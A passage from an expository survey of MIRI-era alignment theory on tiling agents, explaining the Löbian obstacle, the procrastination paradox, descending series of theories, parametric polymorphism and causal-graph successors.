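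Benson-Tilsen is dissatisfied with this repair because the agent in effect sabotages its own self-knowledge. An agent that could rewrite itself might also delete the rule, and nobody has shown that it wouldn't. The rule is harder to state for an agent that uses probabilities, because the agent would have to work out what follows from an event it assigns probability 0. Fallenstein and Soares's verifier couldn't use the rule either, because the rule requires a search through all possible proofs, and the verifier receives only those that the suggester submits.

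## The procrastination paradox, and agents that can never leave the default

The machine with the button and the lever kept waiting because it had no proof that pressing the button was good enough. In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent waits because it has a proof that waiting is fine, but the conclusion is false. Yudkowsky wrote up the idea in *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013) after a MIRI workshop, together with a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) announced this note and six others from the workshop, one of which shows how much trust between agents the theorem still allows.

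### One button and an endless series of agents

Suppose there is one agent for each of the moments 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. Each agent can press a shared button or wait. The utility is 1 if any agent ever presses the button and 0 if none does. Each agent waits if it can prove that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it. This rule seems safe, since an agent loses nothing by waiting if a later one does press.

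Agent 1 can now reason as follows:

1. Agent 2 follows the same rule, so it either presses the button or has proved that a later agent will.
2. If agent 2 has proved something, it is true.
3. So agent 2 presses the button, or a later agent does.
4. Agent 1 has therefore proved that a later agent will press, and its rule tells it to wait.

Agent 2 can reason the same way about agent 3, and agent 3 about agent 4. They all wait, and the utility is 0.

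The mistake is in line 2. Line 1 only describes the agents' program, and lines 3 and 4 follow from the first two. Line 2 is an instance of the soundness schema for the theory the agents reason in, which an observer may be entitled to use even though the agents are not. If the agents reason in ZFC and everything ZFC proves is true, then line 2 is true, and so is the conclusion that a later agent would press if agent 1 waited. But ZFC doesn't prove line 2, so agent 1 can't complete the argument, and it presses the button. Agent 2 would have pressed for the same reason. If each agent could prove that a later one would press, they would all wait and the button would never be pressed.

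One can make this exact. Suppose that the agents don't know their position in the series, so that their program always does the same thing, and that it finds every proof there is. Let W be the sentence "the program presses the button". The program waits exactly if the agents' theory T proves W, so:

W is true if and only if T does not prove W.

Gödel used a sentence of this kind for his first incompleteness theorem. If T proved W, it would also prove that this proof exists and that the program therefore waits, which refutes W. So a consistent T doesn't prove W, the program presses the button, and W is true. If line 2 is added to T as an axiom, however, T can prove W by cases. If T proves W, then W is true by the axiom, and if it doesn't, W is true because the program presses the button. By the earlier argument, T is then inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle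 as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox.

In this version of the story, pressing the button is the default action and is worth 1. Waiting leaves the agent's program as it is, so it is worth whatever the program achieves next. The proof that waiting is acceptable is the same one that would let an agent install a good successor. Here the successor is the same agent a moment later. Its default is also worth 1, and if the agent trusts its successor's verifier, the successor never does worse than its default. Waiting is therefore worth at least 1, which satisfies the comparison criterion. Any method that lets agents approve successors by this proof will also let them procrastinate, unless it treats the button differently.

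The same version shows how the agents can overlook what they lose by waiting. If the agent presses at the next moment, the value of waiting is 1. If it waits at every moment, the model's equation only sets the value of waiting equal to itself. Any number satisfies this, including 1, so the equation doesn't establish that endless waiting is worth 0.

A strict criterion would stop the agents from waiting in this example, because pressing now is worth 1 and waiting can't be worth more. But it fails if pressing is worth 0.5 at the first moment, 0.75 at the second, 0.875 at the third, and so on, always halving the distance to 1, while never pressing is still worth 0. Agent 1 can now argue that agent 2 will either press, for a higher payoff, or wait, having proved that waiting brings a higher payoff still. Every agent can conclude in the same way that waiting is strictly better, so again nobody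 presses.

### An endless series of theories

Löb's theorem only stops a theory from proving its *own* soundness. It seems possible to get around it by giving each agent a different theory. Agent 0 could reason in a theory T₀ that proves the whole soundness schema of T₁, agent 1 could reason in T₁, which proves the soundness of T₂, and so on for ever. No theory in the series vouches for itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had constructed a series like this in their 2013 paper, and all its theories are consistent. The theorem in Yudkowsky's note shows what is wrong with it:

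If each theory in an infinite sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, ... extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models.

A *model* of a theory is a collection of objects in which all its axioms are true. Peano arithmetic is meant to describe the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which are its *standard* model, but it has other models too. *Integers can be infinite*, a section of lecture notes from Trinity College Dublin, shows this by adding a new name, a, to the language of arithmetic, together with the axioms "a is not 0", "a is not 1", "a is not 2" and so on for every ordinary number. Any proof of a contradiction would be finite, so it could use only finitely many of these axioms, say those up to "a is not 1,000". But these are all true if a is 1,001, so they can't contradict arithmetic. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, and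 every consistent theory has a model. In this model, a is different from every ordinary number, so you can't reach it by starting at 0 and adding 1 any finite number of times.

A theory that has *only* nonstandard models proves at least one statement that is false of the ordinary numbers. It can still be consistent, as the earlier example of ZFC plus the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" shows. In a model of that theory, some object counts as a proof of a contradiction, but its code is a nonstandard number, so no one could write the proof down.

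The theorem has a short proof based on the button story. In it, agent n presses the button exactly when Tₙ does not prove "an agent after n presses the button". This rule refers to itself, which the usual technique for self-referential sentences allows as long as a formula of arithmetic can describe the whole series of theories. Any series that a program could generate meets this condition.

1. Tₙ can prove that agent n+1 either presses the button or waits because Tₙ₊₁ proves that an agent after n+1 will press.
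2. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. So in the second case, an agent after n+1 really does press.
3. Tₙ therefore proves that an agent after n presses the button.
4. By the rule, agent n waits. This is the case for every n, so no agent ever presses.
5. The sentence that Tₙ proved in line 3 is therefore false of the ordinary numbers, and Tₙ has no standard model.

Löb's theorem plays no part in this. The proof needs only the self-referential rule and the trust of each theory in the next.

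Like the other theories in the series, T₀ proves that some agent presses, but it also proves of any particular agent one might name that this agent waits. For each such agent, the proof in line 3 is a finite string, so T₀ can verify it and prove that the agent waits. These results don't produce a contradiction in T₀, because a finite proof can deal with only finitely many agents one by one. In any model of T₀, the agent that presses has a nonstandard number, so it comes after every agent that one could reach by counting.

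Line 2 of the proof requires trust in a claim of the form "sooner or later, somebody will do this". A series of theories can escape the theorem by trusting each other about fewer things. Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, constructs one in which everything the theories prove is true, assuming that ZFC is consistent. Theory Tₙ is Peano arithmetic with one extra axiom:

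If the number n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, arithmetic can prove by calculation that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, so each theory proves that the next is consistent. But arithmetic can't prove that no number codes such a proof, since this would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent. The theories therefore can't prove the general statement that every theory in the series proves the next one consistent.

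Consistency is much weaker than soundness, but it is enough for claims that a finite calculation would refute if they were false. In a computable world, "The world is not destroyed at any time t" is such a claim. If it were false, the world would be destroyed at some particular time, and Tₙ₊₁ could prove this by calculation. If Tₙ₊₁ had also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent. Since Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, an agent using Tₙ can trust a proof of this claim in Tₙ₊₁. "Somebody will press the button" is different, because no number of agents that wait can refute it. An endless line of agents can therefore trust each other to keep avoiding a disaster, but this series gives them no grounds for trusting each other to get something done at an unspecified time.

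### Waiting with a proof and waiting without one

Suppose two machines have each left a button unpressed for a million steps. Machine A's default is to press, but at every step its suggester has submitted a proof that waiting is at least as good, and its verifier has accepted it. Machine B's default is to wait. Its verifier has accepted nothing, because its suggester has never submitted a valid proof that pressing is at least as good as waiting.

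Machines A and B look the same from outside, but only A has violated its guarantee. The comparison criterion was supposed to keep A from doing worse than its default, which was worth 1, but A has achieved 0. Machine B has achieved exactly what its default achieves. Its designers may be disappointed, but they chose that default, and the criterion did not guarantee anything better.

Every step in machine A's proofs follows from its axioms, but those axioms allow a theory to trust its successors too far. The remedy is to weaken the theory, because a better suggester would make no difference or would find the bad proof sooner. Machine B does need a better suggester. A stronger theory may also help if the suggester can't prove what it needs about a successor, but the designers might then add so much trust that machine B can make machine A's mistake.

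### Which action the designers make the default

The default determines which action needs a proof. The following comparison, which is not from the literature, changes only the default and keeps the same button, with a payoff of 1 whenever somebody presses it.

If pressing is the default, the suggester must prove that waiting is worth at least 1, which means proving that some later version will press, with no limit on how much later. If every theorem of T is true, the machine waits only when a later version really will press, and otherwise it presses now, so the button always gets pressed. The machine also presses if the suggester proposes nothing or if it can't prove that its successors are trustworthy. The button can stay unpressed forever only if the verifier accepts a false theorem at every step.

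If waiting is the default, the suggester must prove that pressing is worth at least as much as waiting. The proof is short, because pressing is worth 1 and no outcome is worth more. It doesn't refer to later versions of the machine, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply, and a weak theory such as Peano arithmetic is enough. The machine fails only if nobody offers the proof. The designers could write it themselves and store it in the machine, though if they know the task that well, they could also make pressing the default.

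Under the strict criterion, this easy proof is not enough, because the suggester must prove that waiting is worth *less* than 1, and therefore that no later version will press. Assume again that the program finds every proof there is and does the same thing at every step. Let N be the sentence "the program never presses the button".

1. If T proves N, the program presses, so N is false.
2. If T does not prove N, the program waits at every step, so N is true.
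3. N is therefore true exactly if T does not prove it, like the sentence W above.
4. A consistent T does not prove N, so the program never presses.

This machine never leaves its default, although its theory is sound and its search is perfect. Anyone who believes that T is consistent can see that no later version will press and that pressing would be strictly better. The machine can't prove this, because a proof would make the next version press. A sentence of the same form led to the best outcome when pressing was the default, but here it leads to the worst.

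The easy proof under the weak criterion also depends on the payoff. If pressing is worth only 0.9, a machine that waits by default may get stuck like the machine with the button and the lever. A machine that presses by default gets its 0.9 at once unless it has a proof that waiting is worth at least as much.

This seems to recommend making the useful action the default, but designers usually choose a default because they are sure it is harmless. They can be sure of that for a button that can only do good. If pressing the button started a repair that might wreck the machine, they would want a proof before the machine pressed it, and they would accept the risk that the machine might never press it.

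The default can also change over time. For example, it could be to wait for 100 steps and then press the button. If the suggester offers nothing, the machine presses at step 100. Before then, a suggester with something better to offer has time to prove it. Excessive trust can still defeat this default, because a false proof can postpone the press from step 100 on.

### Agents that consult an oracle

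Fallenstein and Soares report that the paradox also arises, in almost the same form, in the probabilistic system of Christiano and colleagues, which was meant to avoid the Löbian obstacle. A system that assigns probabilities to sentences can assign probability 1 to the claim that some agent will press the button, and also probability 1, for each individual agent, to the claim that it won't. This can happen because the probabilities may refer to nonstandard models, in which the agent that presses the button comes after all the ordinary ones.

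Another version uses a *reflective oracle*. Programs that predict each other by simulation can get stuck, because each has to simulate the other first. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that they can query instead. Given a number p and the code of a program, which may itself consult the oracle, it answers whether that program outputs 1 with a probability above or below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer or choose at random. Without this freedom, a program could ask about itself and then do the opposite, making the oracle's answer wrong.

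The agents in this version maximize expected utility and have neither a default action nor a theory to reason in. Let Bₙ be a program that outputs 1 if agent n or a later agent presses the button. Pressing is worth 1 to agent n, and waiting is worth the probability that Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1, so the agent asks the oracle to compare that probability with 1. If it is below 1, the agent presses. If it is exactly 1, pressing and waiting are equally good, so the oracle can give either answer and the agent can either press or wait.

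Bₙ uses the oracle to output 1 with probability p, where p is the probability that agent n presses or Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1. It can't run through the later agents one by one, because it would never finish. Instead, it tosses a coin and queries the oracle on whether p is above or below 1/2. If the coin lands heads, Bₙ stops and outputs 1 for "above" or 0 for "below". If it lands tails, Bₙ tosses again and compares p with 3/4 if the last answer was "above", or with 1/4 if it was "below". It keeps halving the range this way until a coin lands heads.

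The probabilities then have to fit together as follows:

1. Suppose Bₙ outputs 1 with a probability below 1. Since it outputs 1 at least as often as Bₙ₊₁, the probability for Bₙ₊₁ is also below 1.
2. Agent n then certainly presses the button.
3. In that case Bₙ certainly outputs 1, which contradicts the first line.
4. So Bₙ outputs 1 with certainty, and this is so for every n.

Each agent therefore concludes that the button is certain to be pressed later, so it is free to press or wait, and it is consistent for all of them to wait. The oracle's answers about the programs are still correct, since every Bₙ does output 1 each time it is run. But Bₙ outputs 1 because of the oracle's answer, which comes from the way the programs refer to each other, and none of the programs has checked what the agents do. The designers wrongly assumed that Bₙ's output still shows whether somebody presses the button.

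An oracle that makes every agent press at the first opportunity would be just as consistent, so these agents can procrastinate but don't have to. The agents in the theorem about theories must procrastinate, because each has the proof and the rule requires it to wait. Although the oracle version looks milder, neither version guarantees that any agent will press.

### Is infinite time to blame?

One could argue that the paradox is an artefact of infinite time, and that a theory of rational agents shouldn't be expected to handle such cases. No real series of agents is endless, and many sensible ways of choosing fail when an agent can wait as long as it likes. With the payoffs that rise from 0.5 towards 1, even a single person who reasons perfectly has no best time to press, because a later press always has a higher payoff.

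One reply is that a person sees at once that, even in an endless series, the way to make sure somebody presses the original button is to press it. A formal system that can't derive this fails to capture some ordinary piece of human reasoning, and its designers can't be confident about what else it leaves out.

A more definite reply is that the theories in the endless series prove false sentences whether or not the physical world goes on for ever, and some of these sentences are about ordinary programs. Suppose each agent searches for a proof that a later agent will press, and presses if it finds none within a time limit. The limit is long enough to find the short proof that exists. A program that checks the agents one at a time and stops at the first that presses will never stop, but T₀ proves that it will. An operating system that relied on such a theory might install an update because the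 theory proves that the new version will finish starting up, and the new version might hang.

The objection holds for claims with a deadline, such as "this program stops within a million steps". A calculation can settle these claims, so any theory in the series proves only true ones as long as it is consistent. An agent that cares only about what happens before a fixed date could use these theories without falling into the paradox.

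Another way to avoid the paradox is to make delay reduce the payoff. If pressing now is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces the payoff by 1%, waiting is worth at most 0.99. Arithmetic proves this, so no consistent theory that includes arithmetic can prove that waiting is as good. A 1% risk at each step that the series of agents will end has the same effect. Accidental presses don't have this effect, because if each agent that means to wait has a 1% chance of pressing by accident, some agent will eventually press with probability 1, after 100 steps on average, and the agents are right to think that waiting loses nothing.

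Fallenstein and Soares use discounting more generally. They sum the utility from each step, using weights with a finite total, and require a proof that this sum is at least as high for the action as for the default. Suppose that the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that a program can calculate the utility at each step, which lies between 0 and 1. Everything after the fifth step can then change the sum by at most 1/32. If the action is worse than the default by 0.1, calculating the first five steps shows this, even if one assumes the best about the remaining steps for the action and the worst for the default. So if the claim that the action is at least as good were false, a finite calculation would show it. Agents that use Fallenstein's series of theories can trust each other on claims of this kind indefinitely.

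The weights make the utility *continuous*, meaning that events far enough in the future can change it only slightly. The button's utility is not continuous, since after a billion steps of waiting it can still turn out to be 0 or 1. Restricting agents to continuous utilities might also make it possible to prove that those with a reflective oracle choose well. But it substantially restricts what an agent may care about. With a continuous utility, a flourishing civilization that lasts long enough and then dies out is almost as good as one that never ends. Some people would reject this however long the civilization lasted.

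One can also keep the same utility and require that the delays end. The agents' argument resembles an induction with no base case, because each agent's claim that somebody will press depends on the next agent's claim, without end. If there are only ten agents, the tenth can't rely on a later one, so it presses. The other nine can wait, each having correctly proved that somebody will press, and the utility is 1.

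This doesn't require a finite world. Suppose the first agent picks a number, such as 1,000, and each agent that waits must hand a smaller whole number to the next. An agent that holds 0 must press. Ordinary induction on the number then proves that some agent will press, and the agents don't have to trust each other's proofs. The limit need not be known at the start, because the first agent can let the second pick any number. Any *well-founded* order, meaning one with no endless descent, would work in place of the numbers. Successors that reason in weaker and weaker theories, or that trust each other for κ steps, have such a countdown built in.

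A countdown works for the button, which somebody has to press only once. It doesn't work for an operating system that must protect a file through unlimited updates, because the system would run out of permitted updates while the file still needed protection. The weaker trust in Fallenstein's series is enough for that task, because if the file is ever overwritten, a finite calculation can show it.

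## 2013 to 2014: Successors trusted for a limited number of steps

A parent agent can't prove that its own theory is sound, but it can prove that a weaker theory is sound, or trust a child agent for a limited number of steps. Researchers tried both approaches in 2013 and 2014. The versions differ in which resource runs out, and therefore in when an agent has to return to its default action.

### A stack of weaker theories

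In the simplest version, which Fallenstein and Soares define, T₀ is ZFC and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the soundness schema for Tₙ. All these theories are consistent if a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is the assumption logicians usually make to show that ZFC is consistent. Such a cardinal is an infinite number so large that ZFC can't prove there is one. An agent that reasons in T₇ can approve a child that reasons in T₆ without any change to the goal-or-default criterion or the comparison criterion.

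After seven rewrites the agent reasons in T₀. It can still act on the world whenever it finds a proof, but it can't approve another agent that acts on proofs, so it keeps its last program, including any faults. Every rewrite uses up a level, however minor the change. An agent that used its seven rewrites to correct spelling mistakes in its error messages could not install a better suggester afterwards. The goal-or-default criterion doesn't discourage this, because an agent with no rewrites left leads at worst to ∅, which counts as acceptable.

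Starting at a higher level delays the end of the sequence but doesn't prevent it. Combining all the finite levels gives a theory T_ω, which proves that each of them is sound. An agent that reasons in T_ω must give its child a finite level. That level can be as high as the agent likes, but it drops with each later generation. Logicians can continue the levels beyond ω, but any descending sequence of levels still ends after finitely many steps.

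### Herreshoff's descending series

Marcello Herreshoff's series of theories, which he and Yudkowsky published in 2013, has no lowest level. The agents use theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on without end, and each theory proves the soundness of the next.

The obvious definition takes Tₙ to be Peano arithmetic plus the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁. It is circular, since the definition of every theory refers to the next one and there is no last theory to start from. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, writes up a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one series of theories fits such a definition. But the theories in it are inconsistent:

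1. Take any proof in T₀ and add 1 to the number of every theory it mentions. The result is a proof in T₁.
2. T₀ can establish this general fact, so it proves that if T₀ contains a proof of a contradiction, T₁ does too.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is sound, and so that T₁ contains no proof of a contradiction.
4. T₀ therefore proves its own consistency, which a consistent theory can't do.

Herreshoff's version attaches a condition to the trust. The extra axioms of Tₙ now read

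if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁. For any particular n, arithmetic can check the condition by calculation, so each theory still proves the soundness of the next. Adding 1 to all the numbers no longer works as a general method, however. A proof that uses the condition for 4 would turn into one that needs the condition for 5, and arithmetic can't prove the condition for every number at once.

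If ZFC is consistent, so are these theories. Suppose first that ZFC contains a contradiction, and that 1,000 is the first number to code a proof of one. The condition in T₁₀₀₀'s extra axioms is then false, so T₁₀₀₀ is only Peano arithmetic. T₉₉₉ is Peano arithmetic plus the statement that Peano arithmetic is sound, T₉₉₈ is one level higher, and so on up to T₀. ZFC can prove this finite stack consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Now suppose that T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC could verify this by checking the proof, and would then prove that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZFC would be inconsistent.

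However, the agents come to believe that they are in a finite stack. Let S be the sentence "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC".

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves that every theory in the series proves S.
2. Each Tₙ includes Peano arithmetic, so it proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves S.
3. By its extra axioms, Tₙ then proves that if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, S is true.
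4. If n does code such a proof, S is true anyway, since n is an example. So Tₙ proves S in either case.
5. Arithmetic can follow these four lines. By Löb's theorem it therefore proves, without the supposition, that every theory in the series proves S.

Each agent therefore believes that the condition will fail at some later number, and that the agent with that number will have no reason to trust its child, so it will perform its default action and the line will stop. If ZFC is consistent, the condition never fails, so each agent can check that it holds for its own number and builds its child.

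The false belief can lead an agent to break the goal-or-default criterion while holding a valid proof. For example, suppose an action starts a program and pays $20 when the program stops. The program searches the numbers one by one for a proof of a contradiction in ZFC and stops if it finds one. T₀ proves that the program will stop, so the agent starts it. But it runs forever, so the agent gets neither its goal nor the default outcome, since the computer is permanently busy. Yudkowsky's note on the procrastination paradox shows that every infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound has a fault of this kind.

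Fallenstein's series from December 2013 avoids this fault because each theory proves only that the next is consistent, so the argument about S fails at its third line. As in the finite stack, each theory is slightly stronger than the next. But logicians measure the strength of theories by ordinals, the same kind of number as the levels beyond ω, and a sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever. From some point in the series on, all the theories are equally strong by this measure, so an agent that starts there can have endlessly many successors without losing strength by this measure.

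There is little room to strengthen this trust further. It is known that no program can list an endless series of sufficiently strong, 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent. *2-consistency* is stronger than consistency and also rules out false theorems of certain forms, such as S. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) studies whether such series can be defined in ways that no program could carry out, but an agent has to be able to compute which theory its child will use.

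### One theory for every level

When an agent in T₇ approves a child in T₆, its argument doesn't depend on the number 7 and would work equally well for levels 500 and 499. In 2012 Fallenstein used this fact to design a single theory that can stand for any level, and described it in *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*. Fallenstein called the method *parametric polymorphism*, after the programming term for code that works on many types of data without change. Later writers also call it model polymorphism.

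The theory, Tκ, is Peano arithmetic with a new symbol κ, which stands for some whole number. For each formula φ it has the axiom

if κ > 0 and □φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1)

where □ now means provability in Tκ itself, and φ(κ − 1) is the formula φ with κ − 1 in place of κ. If Tκ proves "the file is safe for κ steps", for example, an agent may infer that if κ is above 0, the file is safe for κ − 1 steps. If φ doesn't mention κ, the axiom states that φ is true whenever Tκ proves it, provided that κ is above 0.

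With a contradiction in place of φ, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because Tκ can't prove that κ is above 0. The axioms are true whichever whole number κ stands for, as one can show by induction:

- Let κ be 0. Every new axiom begins "if κ > 0", so all of them are true.
- Assume that the axioms are true when κ is n. Everything Tκ proves is then also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. If Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(n) is true, and since n is now κ − 1, so is φ(κ − 1). This is what the axiom requires.

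Every theorem of Tκ is therefore true for all natural numbers κ. "κ > 0" is not a theorem, because it is false when κ = 0.

### The time-limited rule

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff use Tκ to build agents that tile, but they have to change the criterion of action. The goal and the default outcome now refer to particular times. Write ∅ₛ for "at time s, things are as the default would have left them" and Gₛ for "the goal holds at time s". An agent that acts at time t may perform b only if Tκ proves

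do(b) → for every time s up to t + κ, ∅ₛ ∨ Gₛ

Suppose a parent acts at time t and considers a child with the same theory and the same rule, which will act at time t + 1. The parent has to prove that if it builds the child, ∅ₛ ∨ Gₛ holds for every s up to t + κ. It doesn't know κ, but it knows that κ is either 0 or more than 0, so it can prove each case separately.

If κ is 0, the parent only has to cover the times up to t. The child has done nothing by then, so the default outcome still holds.

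*If κ is above 0*, the parent reasons from the child's program:

1. The child performs b only if Tκ proves that b leads to ∅ₛ ∨ Gₛ for every s up to (t + 1) + κ.
2. By the axiom, b really does lead to ∅ₛ ∨ Gₛ for every s up to (t + 1) + (κ − 1).
3. (t + 1) + (κ − 1) equals t + κ, so the child's action is acceptable for as long as the parent needs.
4. If the child performs no action, the default outcome continues.

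The parent relies on the child's proof for one step fewer than the child claimed. But the child acts one step later, so this shortened period ends at the same time as the period the parent's own proof covers. The parent can therefore build a child with exactly its own program.

The second line needs a form of the axiom in which φ can contain a variable for the action b, because the parent doesn't know which action the child will choose. The axioms in Fallenstein's early attempt covered only sentences with no free variables, so the proof failed where the agent had to reason about all possible proposals at once. Fallenstein posted a corrected version after a reader noticed the gap.

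As an illustration, let κ be 3 and let the parent act at time 10, so it has to cover the times up to 13. Suppose that for a while each agent only builds the next. The parent relies on the child's theorem with κ = 2, the child's theorem at κ = 2 relies on the grandchild's with κ = 1, and so on:

| Agent acting at time | Value of κ at which the parent's proof needs its theorem | Theorem covers times up to |
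|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 13 |
| 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 12 | 1 | 13 |
| 13 | 0 | 13 |

The theorem in the last row is about the moment before the next agent acts, so the current agent can prove it without trusting any other agent. The procrastinating agents lacked this base case. The count restarts with each agent. When the child acts at time 11, it must cover the times up to 11 + κ, which is 14 if κ is 3, and the same proof works. The line of agents can therefore continue forever without any agent moving to a weaker theory.

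The theorem holds for every value of κ, so an outsider who accepts the induction can conclude from such a proof that the action is acceptable at all later times, but the agent can conclude only that it is acceptable up to t + κ.

### What κ could mean to an agent

Under the time-limited rule, an agent doesn't care what happens after time t + κ, but it still can't justify planting a bomb timed to go off just after that. It would have to set the timer to some definite delay, such as 1,000 steps, and to prove the bomb acceptable it would need to prove that κ is less than 1,000. Tκ doesn't prove this, because it is false for most values of κ. Because the agent doesn't know κ, it acts as though every later time mattered.

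Agents of this kind think they might be inconsistent after step κ, but this doesn't affect their choices because their goals don't extend that far. One comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* responds to a suggestion that some later agent would discover that κ is smaller than its own place in the line, and would then fail to build a successor of equal strength. The comment points out that no agent ever discovers anything about κ. The post itself replaces the whole number κ with ordinals, so that an agent can prove that its line is infinite.

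Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not offer Tκ as a belief system for a real agent. It is unclear what it would mean for a rational agent to believe in κ, since no measurement could reveal its value and nothing in the world corresponds to it. κ is also more than a proof device, because the agent's rule mentions it, so the agent would be pursuing a goal that it can't fully interpret. In 2012, Fallenstein had already wondered whether the trick was "just a hack" and thought the proof depended too much on the rounds of the game in which it first appeared.

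*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* summarizes a later MIRI workshop where researchers returned to these doubts. They discussed agents whose safety rule is so strict that the agents would destroy themselves rather than keep running, because they can't prove that they will stay safe. An agent in Herreshoff's series can't approve a copy of itself, only a successor with the next theory, so it would have to rewrite itself whenever it examined its own code. An agent with Tκ can simply keep running. Yudkowsky objected that the Tκ agent passes the test only in form. It trusts its later self because that self is later, so it still requires a change in its successor, though the passage of time supplies that change.

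A second example from the workshop makes this objection more precise. An agent faces a hard decision at time t and sees an exact copy of itself, in the same situation, work out the decision alone and choose action a. The agent can prove that the copy acts only on proofs, so copying its choice would save a great deal of work. But the copy's theorem covers times up to t + κ, and the agent may rely on it only up to t + κ − 1, one step less than it needs. The agent therefore can't trust the copy about the decision it is making now, although it can trust a copy about future decisions.

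One participant in the same discussion did not want agents to pass this test, warning that a reliable predictor could tell the agent "you are about to do a" for any action a. If the agent inferred that it must have a proof, it would do a. On this view, some version of the agent should always have done the checking, as κ ensures.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes a theory that does not count steps. Weaver adds to arithmetic a predicate, *assertible*, for sentences that have a perfect rational justification. His system proves the single statement that all its own theorems are assertible. An agent allowed to act on assertible sentences could therefore rely on an assistant's report of a proof without seeing the proof.

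The system avoids Löb's theorem because it doesn't include the principle that assertible sentences are true. For sentences about assertibility, it also gives up the law that every sentence is either true or false. Either principle would cause trouble with the sentence "this sentence is not assertible". Weaver shows that if the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on.

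This solves the assistant's case more easily than the parent's. If a child may also act on assertible sentences, the parent learns only that it is assertible that the child's action is assertibly acceptable, and each generation adds another layer. The workshop summary describes a similar difficulty with a related idea of Weaver's, in which an agent ignores any number of layers of "it is provable that". A parent can prove that the child's proof will have some number of layers, but can't prove which number.

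### Utilities and the button

In 2012 Fallenstein wasn't sure that parametric polymorphism would survive the move from safety rules to expected utility. The 2014 paper by Fallenstein and Soares uses Fallenstein's sound series for this purpose instead, together with discounting. The comparison criterion then compares two endless sums:

γ₀·EU(o, a, 0) + γ₁·EU(o, a, 1) + ... ≥ γ₀·EU(o, d, 0) + γ₁·EU(o, d, 1) + ...

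Here EU(o, a, t) is the expected utility the agent receives at step t if it takes action a now, d is its default action π_fb(o), and the weights γ₀, γ₁, … have a finite sum. The utility at each step lies between 0 and 1.

Fallenstein and Soares replace the inequality with an equivalent one. For all numbers M and N:

(the action's sum up to step M) + (all the weight after step M) ≥ (the default's sum up to step N)

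The left-hand side is the most the action could be worth, given its first steps, because it assumes a utility of 1 at every step after M. The right-hand side is the least the default could be worth. If the action's true total is at least the default's, the new inequality holds for every M and N. As M and N grow, the two sides approach the true totals, so if the new inequality holds for every M and N, the original inequality is true. A program can therefore refute the original inequality by finding a single pair M and N for which the new one fails, as long as it can calculate the weights, their total and the utilities as fractions.

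Fallenstein's series supports trust in claims that a calculation could refute, so the parent can conclude that the inequality is true whenever the child proves it. The rest of the structural argument then holds, and there is no limit on the number of successors. Fallenstein and Soares only sketch this last step. The utilities are still expectations that somebody has to supply in computable form, so the result does not extend to an agent whose model of the world is not computable.

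Each kind of trust leads to a different result in the procrastination paradox when pressing the button is the default, the payoff is 1 whenever somebody presses it, and there is no discounting. With the finite stack, an agent in T₇ may wait because it trusts its successor in T₆, but the agent in T₀ has no successor it can trust, so it presses the button after at most seven delays. In Herreshoff's series, each agent proves that a later one will press, so they all wait. In Fallenstein's sound series, no calculation could refute the claim that somebody will press, so the agent can't rely on a successor's proof of it and presses the button itself.

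Agents that use Tκ also press. If the requirement is that somebody presses by time t + κ, an agent that wants to wait at time t must also prove this for κ = 0, when the deadline is t itself and waiting would miss it. This rule is stricter than necessary, because it also prevents an agent from leaving the task to a simple timer that is certain to press at the next step.

Fallenstein and Soares say that a solution to the Löbian obstacle should not reintroduce the procrastination paradox. They call their own solutions partial and leave finding a satisfactory one as an open problem.

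### Successors in a causal graph

The structural argument for approving a successor depends on an action's utility splitting into a sum over what the successor might see. The report *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, May 2014) describes a kind of environment in which the agent can prove that it splits this way.

A causal graph consists of nodes joined by arrows, where each node's value depends on the nodes whose arrows lead into it. The agent is one of the nodes, A. It receives an observation through another node, O, and a function π determines its action a in response. The agent can build a successor if A influences another node, A′, that can itself become an agent. A′ has its own observation node, O′, and A's action a determines the function π′ that A′ follows.

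Soares's criterion of action is

E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := π_fb(o))]

U is utility and E is expected value. The expression do(A := a) means setting node A to a from outside, whatever π would have chosen. The default therefore has a definite value even when the agent is certain not to take it, so the trick with spurious counterfactuals does not work. Soares describes the criterion in words as a proof that the action brings "more expected utility" than the default, but the formula also allows a tie, as the structural argument requires.

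To approve an action a that turns A′ into an agent with the function π′, the parent has to prove four things in its theory T:

- *The child follows the same kind of rule.* Whatever the child does is either its default action or an action that the child's theory T′ proves to be at least as good as that default. The parent can normally see this from the child's program. The child need not have the same program as the parent.
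- *The child's default is good enough.* If the child always took its default action, the expected utility would be at least that of the parent's own default.
- *The child's theory is sound.* T proves the soundness schema for T′.
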